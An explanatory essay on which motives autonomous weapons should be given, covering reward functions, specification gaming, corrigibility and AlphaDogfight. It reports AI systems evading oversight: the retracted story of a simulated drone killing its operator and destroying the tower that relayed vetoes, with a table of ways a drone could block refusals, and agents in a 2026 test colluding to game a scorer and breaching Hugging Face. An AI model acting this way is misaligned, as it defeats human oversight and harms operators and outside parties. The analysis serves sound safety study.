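# What autonomous weapons should be made to want, and the risks of engineering their reasons for fighting

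## What it means to give a weapon a goal

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades, and the war between Russia and Ukraine has produced cheap drones that meet this definition or come close. Designers must give such a weapon some basis for its choices, such as a score to maximise, a list of forbidden targets, a penalty for its own destruction or a rule about whose orders count. Which of these they should build in is a question partly for military law and the ethics of war, and partly for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

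Suppose an armed drone is ordered to stop the vehicles on a road. A soldier given that order would fill in a great deal from training, custom and common sense, but the drone has only what its builders gave it. The order doesn't specify whether the drone should dive into a truck and destroy itself or drop a charge and return. Nor does it specify whether a school bus counts as a vehicle, or an ambulance, or a lorry whose driver has climbed out with his hands up. It doesn't cover which recalls to obey, and one could come from the drone's commander, a different unit, or an enemy who has learned the codes. It also has no end point, so the drone might continue until dusk, until it has burned ten trucks, or until its battery dies, even if a ceasefire has begun.

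### Which weapons count as autonomous

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers any system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they need no further input before attacking. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed, although the glossary still defines an operator as a person. Governments have no agreed international definition, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the American one depends on the operator's role in choosing targets rather than the machine's sophistication.

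Some older machines therefore qualify. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming fire faster than a person could react. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, another was arguably the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

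A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may attack only an individual target or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The drone's order could therefore fall on either side of the line. If the commander has seen a convoy and means those trucks, the drone is carrying out a human choice, but if he means whatever comes along, the software chooses the target. A human's choice can also stop applying while the weapon is in flight. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now attack them individually.

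The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* still quoted the 2023 text as current policy.

### What weapons select for themselves in 2026

Usually a person picks the target and the machine completes the attack. An operator marks a tank on the screen, and software steers the last seconds of the flight, keeping its lock even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (early 2026) explained that the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone flying in Ukraine, can do everything, including the strike, once a human has selected the target. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes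 with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though from a low base. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a weapons specialist judged that drones with such functions are still a small percentage of the millions both sides have launched, and that nobody has a reliable count.

There are few exceptions, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drone found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software. The examples they recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that about two years ago, ten of its quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?*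 (2026) repeated the claim from *New Scientist*, but added "if true" and called the mission a one-off. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it using a map that a person had drawn.

The best documented case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had cameras but no radio link to their operators. According to a *New York Times* investigation, the software in one of them chose its target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks that its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Investigators could reconstruct this only because the computer in the wreckage was not encrypted.

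Even in this case, accounts differ on how much the machine chose. Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Salon says the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose the final aim point, a lesser kind of autonomy than the V2U's. Both descriptions fit the same flight, but they differ on whether "the target" was the station or the tanks.

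A similar ambiguity explains an apparent contradiction in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper denies that anyone has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and later warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The denial uses a demanding definition, in which a person gives the machine a goal and the machine works out its own route, finds and identifies the target, and decides how to strike it. The directive requires only that the weapon select and attack targets. A drone with a camera, trained to recognize one category of object, can meet that requirement while having almost nothing that could be called a goal.

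A drone's hardware doesn't determine whether a human controls its attacks. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run an entire attack by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. That is a policy, and such policies are under pressure because jamming a radio link doesn't stop a drone that can attack without one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. Orders are also becoming more general. In October the US Air Force said that an F-22 pilot had given high-level tactical directives to an uncrewed jet in flight, and that the jet's own software had carried them out.

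### How a motive gets into a machine

A motive here means whatever in a system regularly leads it to act one way rather than another. Designers can give a system a motive in three main ways.

Engineers can write rules for a weapon to follow. When Iron Dome's radar detects an object, for example, the system checks details such as the object's direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. An engineer can read these rules line by line and predict what the weapon will do with a given reading. But the rules cover only what their author thought of, which may not include a school bus. Drones with AI guidance add a recogniser that has learned from example pictures. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, describes the result in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control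 surfaces to fly at a match. Training teaches such a drone what a propane tank looks like, but the instruction to hit one is still a written rule, and recognising the tank gives the drone no information about who is sheltering next door.

Designers can also train the behaviour with a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does. The agent, usually in a simulator, tries one action after another, and the training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For the drone on the road, an invented reward function might be

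R = 10v − 30d − 100c

where v is the number of vehicles stopped, d is 1 if the drone is lost and 0 if it returns, and c is the number of civilians killed. Suppose an attack is sure to cost the drone. Against two trucks it scores 20 − 30 = −10, worse than doing nothing, and a well-trained agent will hold back. Against four trucks it scores +10, and the agent will dive. Nobody wrote a rule about caution or sacrifice. Both came out of the number 30, and had the designers set it at zero the drone would spend itself on the first truck it saw.

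The newest method is to train values into a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train the model to predict vast amounts of text, then train it further on answers that people, or other models working from written principles, have marked as better or worse. The resulting dispositions are spread over billions of numerical settings, so an engineer cannot open a file and look up how the model would treat an ambulance. But the model can take an order in ordinary words and fill in the gaps much as a person would. Most such models are too large to run aboard a small drone. Transformer describes a division of labour in which a cheap onboard computer decides in a split second whether something is a target, while more powerful models in distant data centres handle the earlier steps. That is why a chatbot's values became a military matter, and why Anthropic,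 which makes Claude, and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons.

The White House memorandum requires military AI to have "steerability", the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

### Objective, constraint and motive

An objective is the outcome that the designers say the system's choices should bring about, such as no vehicle getting past the bridge before dark. A constraint, such as not firing on an ambulance, is a limit that every action must satisfy, however much the action would advance the objective.

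A penalty is easy to mistake for a constraint. The invented reward function subtracts 100 points for each civilian killed and adds 10 for each truck stopped. Leaving aside any risk to the drone, an agent that maximises its expected score will fire at a single truck whenever the chance of killing one civilian is below 10 per cent. If one attack could stop a column of eleven trucks, the agent will accept the certain death of a civilian, because it gains 110 points and loses 100. The designers may have believed that they had forbidden the killing of civilians, when they had only set how many trucks would outweigh a death. A constraint would remove civilian deaths from the score and rule out any action whose estimated chance of killing a civilian reached a set ceiling. The agent would then maximise 10v − 30d among the remaining actions.

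Somebody must then choose the ceiling, which can hardly be zero, because a camera never gives perfect certainty and the drone would never fire. The Pentagon's directive also allows some risk of error. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it rules out meeting that standard by never attacking. Under the directive, a weapon must also break off or ask the operator for further input if it cannot finish its attack within the area and period its commander intended. This rule answers one of the questions that the bare order left open.

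The motive is what the finished system actually acts on. When designers write the goal as a rule, the motive closely matches what they stated, apart from bugs. In a trained system the two can differ, because the designers choose only the score or the examples, and the training procedure produces the motive from them.

It also matters whether a motive is felt. A drone trained with the 30-point penalty will turn away from heavy fire, and a person watching might call it frightened. The penalty works like fear in that it reliably moves the drone away from danger, and an engineer needs to know only this to predict the drone's flight. But it gives no reason to think that the drone experiences anything. Below, a weapon's "loyalty" or "attachment" likewise refers only to how it behaves, unless the question is explicitly about feeling.

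### How a stated goal goes wrong

Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it with the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

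In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. This can happen even when the reward is sound. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still played skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Running right and getting the coin had earned identical scores in training, so the researchers could not have used the training record to tell which goal the agent had learned.

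Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let authorised people correct it, recall it or switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Corrigibility goes beyond what the White House memorandum calls "controllability", which is people's ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An off switch gives people that ability only if the machine does not work against the switch. The Zaporizhzhia drones lacked even an off switch, and with no antenna for reaching an operator, they could not have received a recall order even if their software would have obeyed it.

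### The candidate motives

In 2005 Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command predicted that machines would do a better job than human soldiers. He said that machines never go hungry, feel no fear and remember every order, and that "they don't care if the guy next to them has just been shot." *Warfare* quotes him when it lists the military attractions of such weapons. Johnson saw it as an advantage that machines lack fear for themselves and concern for comrades, which would leave the mission as their only motive. Designers have at least five possible motives to choose from. If they combine several, someone has to decide which takes priority when two conflict.

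- Mission. The drone counts stopped vehicles, and everything else on the road matters only as a help or a hindrance.
- Survival, meaning some price on the drone's own loss, like the 30 points above. It governs when to break off and come home.
- Law. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, and to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Designers could build this in as a constraint or as a cost.
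- Comrades: an attachment, in the form of extra weight on the welfare of particular people, such as the infantry platoon dug in beside the road.
- Authority, or loyalty to one person, institution or body of law over others. The drone's response to a recall depends on it, and so does its response to an order that it ought to refuse.

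## Weapons that pursue only the mission

A bare mission score such as "enemy aircraft shot down" teaches an untrained agent almost nothing, even though the mission looks like the easiest of the five motives to build because designers must state what the weapon is for anyway. Engineers have to add other terms to the score, and those terms decide a good deal about how the machine fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, the agent that Lockheed Martin entered in AlphaDogfight, a simulated air combat contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held in 2019 and 2020.

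### Scoring a dogfight

Each agent flew a simulated F-16 fighter against another one at close range. The simulator had no guns. An aircraft did damage for as long as it held its opponent inside a cone, two degrees wide, that projected from its nose and reached from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet, a limit that pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

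The simulator itself rewarded only damage dealt. A beginner that moves the controls more or less at random will hardly ever get an opponent into so narrow a cone, and without a score it has nothing to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore used reward shaping, which means paying the agent for steps that usually lead to success. These were their main terms:

- Position. The agent gained points for sitting behind the opponent with its nose on the target, and lost points when the opponent did the same to it.
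- Damage dealt. It gained points for pointing almost exactly at the opponent from a useful range.
- Damage taken. It lost points while the opponent was pointing at it in the same way.
- Altitude. It lost up to 4 points near the hard deck. Half of that penalty already applied at 1,300 feet, so flying low cost the agent something before it cost the fight.

The team trained three policies (learned rules that turn what the agent observes into what it does), each with its own mix of terms. The Control Zone policy tried to reach the area behind an opponent's tail where the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. In the published formula, its position term is worth about +1 when the agent is directly behind with its nose on the target, and about −1 when the two aircraft meet head-on. For the other two policies, the Aggressive Shooter and the Conservative Shooter, the engineers replaced this term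 with one that only penalised pointing the nose away from the opponent, so it is zero both from directly behind and head-on. Both shooters learned to attack from every side, including the front.

The two shooters differed in how their points varied with distance. The Aggressive Shooter's multiplier for a shot was 4 at 1,000 feet and fell to 2 at 2,900 feet, while the Conservative Shooter's was 3 throughout. The aggressive policy therefore had more to gain from a shot inside 1,950 feet and less from one beyond that. It went for the close shots that do most damage and left itself open to counter-moves. The conservative policy held on to any position from which it could keep scoring, even slowly. In the team's tests, the Conservative Shooter did better against aggressive opponents than against defensive ones, while the Aggressive Shooter did slightly better against defensive opponents than against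 aggressive ones.

The weight given to damage taken can change an agent's tactics just as sharply. In an invented example, the agent's score is damage dealt minus w times damage taken. On average, the agent deals 60 points of damage and takes 40 in a head-on pass, and deals 30 and takes 5 in a patient chase from behind. With w at 0.5, the pass scores 40 and the chase 27.5, so a well-trained agent chooses the pass. With w at 1, the pass scores 20 and the chase 25, so it chooses the chase. The switch comes at a w of about 0.86. An engineer could honestly describe the objective as winning the dogfight with either weight.

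A fourth network in Lockheed's agent, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three policies would fly the aircraft. The selector's score depended mainly on damage dealt, weighted at +5, and damage taken, weighted at −5, with smaller terms for aim and altitude. The engineers included altitude because a risky sequence of switches could take the aircraft too low, even though each policy had separately learned to avoid the ground.

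Pope and colleagues also trained a version of the selector without the smaller terms. They tested each version in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The version that learned from the two damage terms alone won 150, lost 59 and drew 91. Two later versions commanded the same three policies, but their score included aim and altitude again. They won 179 and 184, lost 60 and 58, and drew 61 and 58. The damage-only selector therefore lost about as often as the others, but more of its fights ended in draws. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller terms, because the engineers changed the mix of starting positions in training at the same time.

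Shaping has its own risks. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that hosted the contest, warn that shaping terms tend to encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend, and that they can keep an agent from finding the best tactics because the developer has already specified part of the solution. Their own most advanced agents learned mostly by fighting earlier copies of themselves, on tasks that started easy and gradually became the real one.

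### AlphaDogfight and the head-on attack

DARPA chose eight teams for the contest. At the first trial, in November 2019, their agents struggled just to fly. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said that by January the agents were doing things that looked to pilots a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres. The final took place on 18–20 August 2020. The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second. On the third, the top four competed in a knockout, and the winner then fought a human pilot.

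The champion was Falco, an agent from a small American company called Heron Systems. Heron trained it for about five weeks in billions of simulated dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA* (2020). Its opponents were a league of 102 other agents with different reward structures and ways of controlling the plane. In the last round of the knockout, Falco beat Lockheed's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. The Center for Public Integrity (2020) reported that Banger never fired a shot. The builders of Lockheed's agent reported that it also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0.

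Falco would turn straight towards its opponent at the start, fire as the two aircraft closed, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun shots from angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. Javorsek said both sides routinely broke these limits in the simulator. But Banger thought the rules had left him with habits, and that the agent exploited his reluctance to risk a collision.

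The distance rule is mainly meant to prevent training accidents, but it is also useful in war. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. That could not happen in AlphaDogfight, because the fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero. Against other agents, Falco scored 213 kills for 16 losses. If wreckage had brought down Falco after one in ten of its kills, its losses would have more than doubled, to about 37, and it could not have learned to avoid wreckage from the way the contest was scored.

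The Center for Public Integrity linked the tactic to the absence of any instinct for self-preservation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lockheed's agent also attacked from the front, even though it lost points whenever an opponent had it in its sights. When two aircraft point at each other, both do damage, and the gains and losses roughly cancel until one aircraft's aim slips. Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that Falco won many of its fights with Lockheed's agent in the fractions of a second when the other aircraft's nose strayed off target. A head-on pass is therefore worth the risk for the agent with the steadier aim, even if the damage it takes counts against it.

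The conditions suited the agents. They knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which no real sensor provides, and the cone meant that their designers didn't have to teach them when to fire. But Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, and it probably helped him that he felt none of the strong forces of a hard turn. He could also adapt during the match, while the agents could not. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the hard deck, which Heron's agents had hit almost half the time when they were on the defensive in earlier trials. Heron had since made avoiding it a priority, and Banger lasted longer but still lost.

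Agents of this kind later flew a real aircraft. In April 2024 DARPA announced that AI agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16 the previous September. The tests progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Both aircraft now had people in them, so a near miss put lives at risk. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. It didn't disclose who won.

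### An operator with a veto

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike. Hamilton said the drone earned points by destroying sites, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower used to send the refusals.

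No such test took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* includes both the story and Hamilton's retraction. He said that he had misspoken and that the drone was part of a "thought experiment", and an Air Force spokesperson said that the service had run no such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it does describe a real weakness in scoring rules, which a small calculation can show.

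Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator vetoes four of them.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Ignores them, with no penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignores them, at 15 points per ignored veto | 100 | −60 | 40 |
| Stops the vetoes from arriving | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stops them by destroying the tower, at a penalty of 50 | 100 | −50 | 50 |

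Without a penalty, the drone scores more by ignoring the operator. A penalty of 15 points makes obedience the better choice, 60 points against 40, because each ignored veto now loses the drone more points than the site is worth. As with any penalty, a large enough reward would outweigh it. It also stops working once the drone can prevent a veto from reaching it, because the penalty applies only to vetoes that the drone has received and ignored. Deducting 50 points for destroying the tower removes the incentive to do so. But the drone might fly behind a ridge that blocks the radio, or strike before the operator has had time to answer, and either is worthwhile if it loses the drone fewer than 40 points. The designers must think of every such method and set a penalty for each.

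With a hard constraint, software separate from the trained agent keeps the weapon locked until it receives an authenticated approval for that particular target, so a missing reply now counts as a refusal. The drone can destroy only the six approved sites, and if it knocks out the tower, no approvals arrive and its score falls from 60 to zero. The War Zone asked at the time why the drone in the story merely lost points for attacking its own side, when geofencing (a software boundary that a machine cannot cross) or some other means could have ruled the attack out. The designers could also leave the weapon unlocked and award points only for approved sites. The drone would have a similar incentive to keep the link open, but its restraint would depend on what it had learned.

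Constraints have gaps too. A geofence around the operator's building does not protect a tower down the road. The lock also leaves 40 points that the drone could earn if the operator said yes more often, so an agent that writes the operator's threat reports would gain by making the vetoed sites look more dangerous. The lock also lowers the drone's score when the enemy jams the radio. If the link fails on half of all sorties and the drone must then hold its fire, its average score drops from 60 to 30. A drone that needed no approval would still score 100, and a commander under pressure might find that persuasive. But the score does not reflect why the operator refused the four sites, which may have been decoys or stood next to a hospital.

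One practical objection to this story is that a drone that learns by trial and error can discover the value of destroying a tower only if the simulator contains a tower, lets the drone attack it and stops the vetoes once the tower is destroyed. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving the tower out, at least until the drone operated somewhere with a tower. More general agents, however, can work out for themselves how their scoring system works.

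In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, with an automated scorer to judge the answers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately collaborated instead, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an inquiry he and others carried out for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours the agents developed a general way of cheating, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. In the process they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the scorer worked, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) likewise describes the attack as part of their research into exploiting it. The investigators relied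 heavily on one of the models involved to sift the evidence and could not rule out that it had misled them. If their reading is right, the agents harmed an outside company as a means to a better mark, much as the imaginary drone destroyed a tower.

### Points for kills in Ukraine

Ukraine runs a points system of this kind for human soldiers, known as ePoints or Army of Drones Bonus. Units submit video of their strikes, officials verify the results, and the units exchange their points for drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, which relays a report in *The Times*, dates the launch to 2024 and says that in spring 2026 units earned 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and 8 for wounding one. Units also earn points for destroying vehicles, electronic warfare systems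 and positions. The defence ministry publishes a ranking of units by score.

About 95 per cent of drone units had joined the scheme by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). In the shop's first year, units ordered equipment worth $1 billion and suppliers delivered around 500,000 items to more than 400 units, according to ministry figures reported in Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

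The ministry keeps changing the scoring. In September 2025 it doubled the points for hitting soldiers, as Russia turned to small infantry assault groups. That December it began to award points for evacuations with ground robots, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* reported that in March 2026 the ministry extended the system to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, and added a multiplier for new ways of using uncrewed systems. In April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. On 4 December it announced that shooting down a jet-powered attack drone would earn five times as many points as shooting down an ordinary propeller-driven one.

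Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in April that Ukrainian forces had killed or seriously wounded more than 35,300 Russian soldiers in March, and that raising the points for hitting personnel six months earlier had "paid off". By his earlier figures, drones killed or seriously wounded about 240,000 soldiers in 2025, an average of 20,000 a month. These figures can't show how much of the increase the points caused. The March figure may cover more than drones. Russia's new tactics probably put more infantry in the open, and the programme kept taking in new kinds of unit. Points also reward filming and reporting a strike, so some of the increase may reflect better records. All the numbers come from the ministry that runs the scheme and uses it, in Fedorov's words, as "a foundation for troop motivation".

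The tariff has gaps typical of a reward function. If a unit that has wounded a soldier can claim the higher score for a kill by striking him again, the tariff awards 4 extra points for killing a man who may already be out of the fight and therefore protected by the law of armed conflict. This is an inference from the point values, not evidence that any unit has done it. A unit that scores well can also buy more drones and score again, while one that holds a quiet stretch of front earns little, however useful its presence is to the army.

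A human unit has other reasons for fighting, which limit how far the tariff can distort its decisions. Lieutenant Colonel Denys Poliachenko, a drone commander, told *The Times* that his soldiers understand they are "defending the country" and earning equipment at the same time. They also have orders, and officers who can see when chasing points has become foolish. A drone that had learned only from the tariff would have none of these. It would also be harder to redirect. The ministry can announce new rates and expect crews to read them the same day, but Lockheed's engineers needed up to a week to train a policy selector and up to a month to train the policies it chooses among. Designers can shorten that delay by making target values a setting that the agent reads before each flight, but they must then train it on a wide range of values.

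### Winning fights and serving a commander

Evidence from air combat mostly suggests that agents can win engagements with nothing but a mission. This weakens one argument for giving machines an interest in their own survival, which is that agents with only a mission fight badly. Falco fought with a narrow repertoire and extreme aggression, and it beat seven other teams' agents and an expert pilot. Even when rewarded only for damage, Lockheed's selector won more than twice as many fights as it lost. Adding reward terms for aim and altitude improved it by helping it learn to win, without giving it any purpose beyond the fight.

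The claim is stronger if fighting well means doing what the commander needs. In a simulated dogfight the two are nearly the same, since the commander wants the other aircraft shot down and the score measures that. Tim Grayson of DARPA said in 2020 that the agency had picked dogfighting because it is a "closed-world problem", and contrasted it with managing a wider battle. Pope and colleagues mention escort as one of the harder missions that pilots move on to after dogfighting. An escort fighter succeeds when the bomber it protects reaches its target and comes home, even if the fighter never fires. If it were rewarded only for damage, it would leave the bomber for the first enemy it could shoot at, and an enemy who knew this could lure it away with a cheap decoy. Rewarding it only for the bomber's safe return would favour turning the bomber back at the first sign of trouble. Rewarding it both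 for the bomber reaching the target and for its safe return requires somebody to decide how much risk to the bomber the target is worth.

A defender of the pure mission motive can rightly reply that these are badly written missions. A complete score would count the bomber, the tower, the hospital and the value of having the aircraft back tomorrow, and an agent that pursued only this score would serve its commander well. But such a score already gives weight to survival, civilian deaths and disobedience. The mission therefore includes the other candidate motives, and the designers still have to choose how much each one counts.

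Making an agent more skilled doesn't close the gap between what it is scored on and what it is meant to do, and can make that gap more dangerous. An agent that can barely fly will never find the tower, but a capable one may. The extreme case is what the researchers Matei and Bertino call mission individuation, in which a military AI wants to complete its mission even if that means sacrificing its own operators, and would score very well for doing so.

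The air-combat results also leave part of the claim untested, because they don't show how much of the agent's skill depended on being penalized for danger to its own aircraft. All thirteen versions of Lockheed's selector lost points when an opponent had them in its sights, and the team published no results for a version that could lose its aircraft without losing points.

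## Whether a fighting machine should value its own survival

Commanders have an ordinary reason to weigh the loss of a machine, since it cost money and they will want to use it again. Researchers disagree about whether a weapon should also have a motive for self-preservation that could stop it from continuing its mission. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, expects machines without this motive to treat civilians better, while Sorin Matei, who studies communication technology at Purdue University, expects such machines to destroy each other and the people who built them.

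### Holding fire in doubt

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, gives six reasons why future robots might behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. The first is that robots don't need self-preservation as "a foremost drive, if at all", and a commander can sacrifice them when necessary. A soldier who sees a man with something in his hands may die if he waits to find out what it is. A robot can wait or move closer, and if the man turns out to be hostile, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

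A small invented calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the man is about to attack. If the robot waits and he attacks, he destroys it, at a cost of L points. If the robot shoots and he is a civilian, the cost is 100 points, as in the reward function for the drone on the road. Leaving out everything else at stake, shooting has the lower expected cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × 100

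With L at 30, the robot shoots once p passes 77 per cent. That threshold would fall to 50 per cent if the robot valued itself as highly as a civilian, and to 10 per cent if it valued itself nine times as highly as a civilian. With L at zero, self-protection never gives it a reason to shoot.

A robot without fear for its own survival has one less reason to shoot, but that doesn't make it more cautious. If it is rewarded for killing enemies, it may still fire on a guess, and it can press an attack that a pilot would break off, as Falco did in its near-collisions in AlphaDogfight. Waiting helps only if the robot can tell a toy gun from a rifle when it gets closer, and Arkin lists better target recognition among the "daunting problems" still to solve. His evidence about soldiers also has less to do with fear than his argument needs. He relies on a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General,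 in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The findings he reports link mistreatment to anger, heavy combat, mental health problems and the loss of a team member, but none of them measures fear for one's own life.

L does not have to be zero, either. Opinio Juris' *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier?* points out that armies are often willing to lose many soldiers to protect vital equipment. The law requires armies to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which includes keeping an important machine. An uncrewed bomber that took years to build might therefore have a high L for the same reason that a warship does. Arkin's argument works best for expendable machines.

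### Machines that obey too well

Matei argues the opposing case in *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He thinks the danger is obedience rather than rebellion. He imagines weapons so precise that nearly every shot has its intended effect. When commanders ask for a result, the machines calculate the losses it will require and accept them without hesitation. Against a weaker enemy, this may go well for the stronger side. Matei cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost about 300 combatants and Iraq lost between 8,000 and 50,000. Between equals, he expects the fighting to go on until the last two machines destroy each other or one remains, "half-burned on the battlefield". He proposes a law that greater precision means heavier losses for one's own side in a war between equals.

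Mission individuation, the readiness to sacrifice operators for the mission, is a related danger. Matei wrote about it earlier with the computer scientist Elisa Bertino in *Can N-version Decision-Making Prevent the Rebirth of HAL 9000 in Military Camo?* (2018). In both cases the mission outranks everything else. Fear of destruction might stop a machine from fighting to the last, but it would not by itself protect an operator, and it could give the machine another reason to sacrifice him if his orders put the machine at risk. HAL 9000, the computer in the paper's title, kills most of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it.

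Their remedy is the Golden Rule: an AI should treat other AIs and humans as it would want them to treat it. This explains why Matei wants machines to fear their own annihilation. A machine that doesn't mind being destroyed could destroy everyone else without breaking the rule. But a machine that does mind would have to refuse to fire at all if it took the rule literally, since its enemies don't want to be shot either. The designers would need to add exceptions for lawful attacks, and those exceptions would then largely determine when the machine fires. Matei says that all combatants have an interest in building machines this way, but if only one side did so, its machines might retreat from an enemy's fearless ones.

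To apply the rule, Matei and Bertino propose N-version decision-making, in which several (N) independent routines judge each decision. In Matei's version, each routine has slightly different information and a command to preserve itself, and the routines assess how likely the decision is to show "respect" for other AIs, human rules and operators, rather than how efficient it is. Engineers similarly make software tolerate faults by having several teams write the same program separately, so that one team's bug doesn't determine the result.

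The benefit depends on the routines making different mistakes. Suppose three routines must all agree before a strike, and each approves 10 per cent of bad strikes. If their errors are independent, together they approve only one bad strike in 1,000. If all three learned from the same misleading pictures, they may approve one in ten, as a single routine would. Requiring agreement also blocks more good strikes. If each routine approves a good strike 90 per cent of the time, three independent ones all approve it only 73 per cent of the time.

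In his Strategy Bridge essay, Matei leaves most of the engineering undone. He doesn't explain how a routine would measure respect, how many routines must approve, or what would count as fear in software. He also doesn't say whether the machine's survival or its operator's should take priority when the two conflict. He says that full implementation "will take decades to solve" and isn't his main point.

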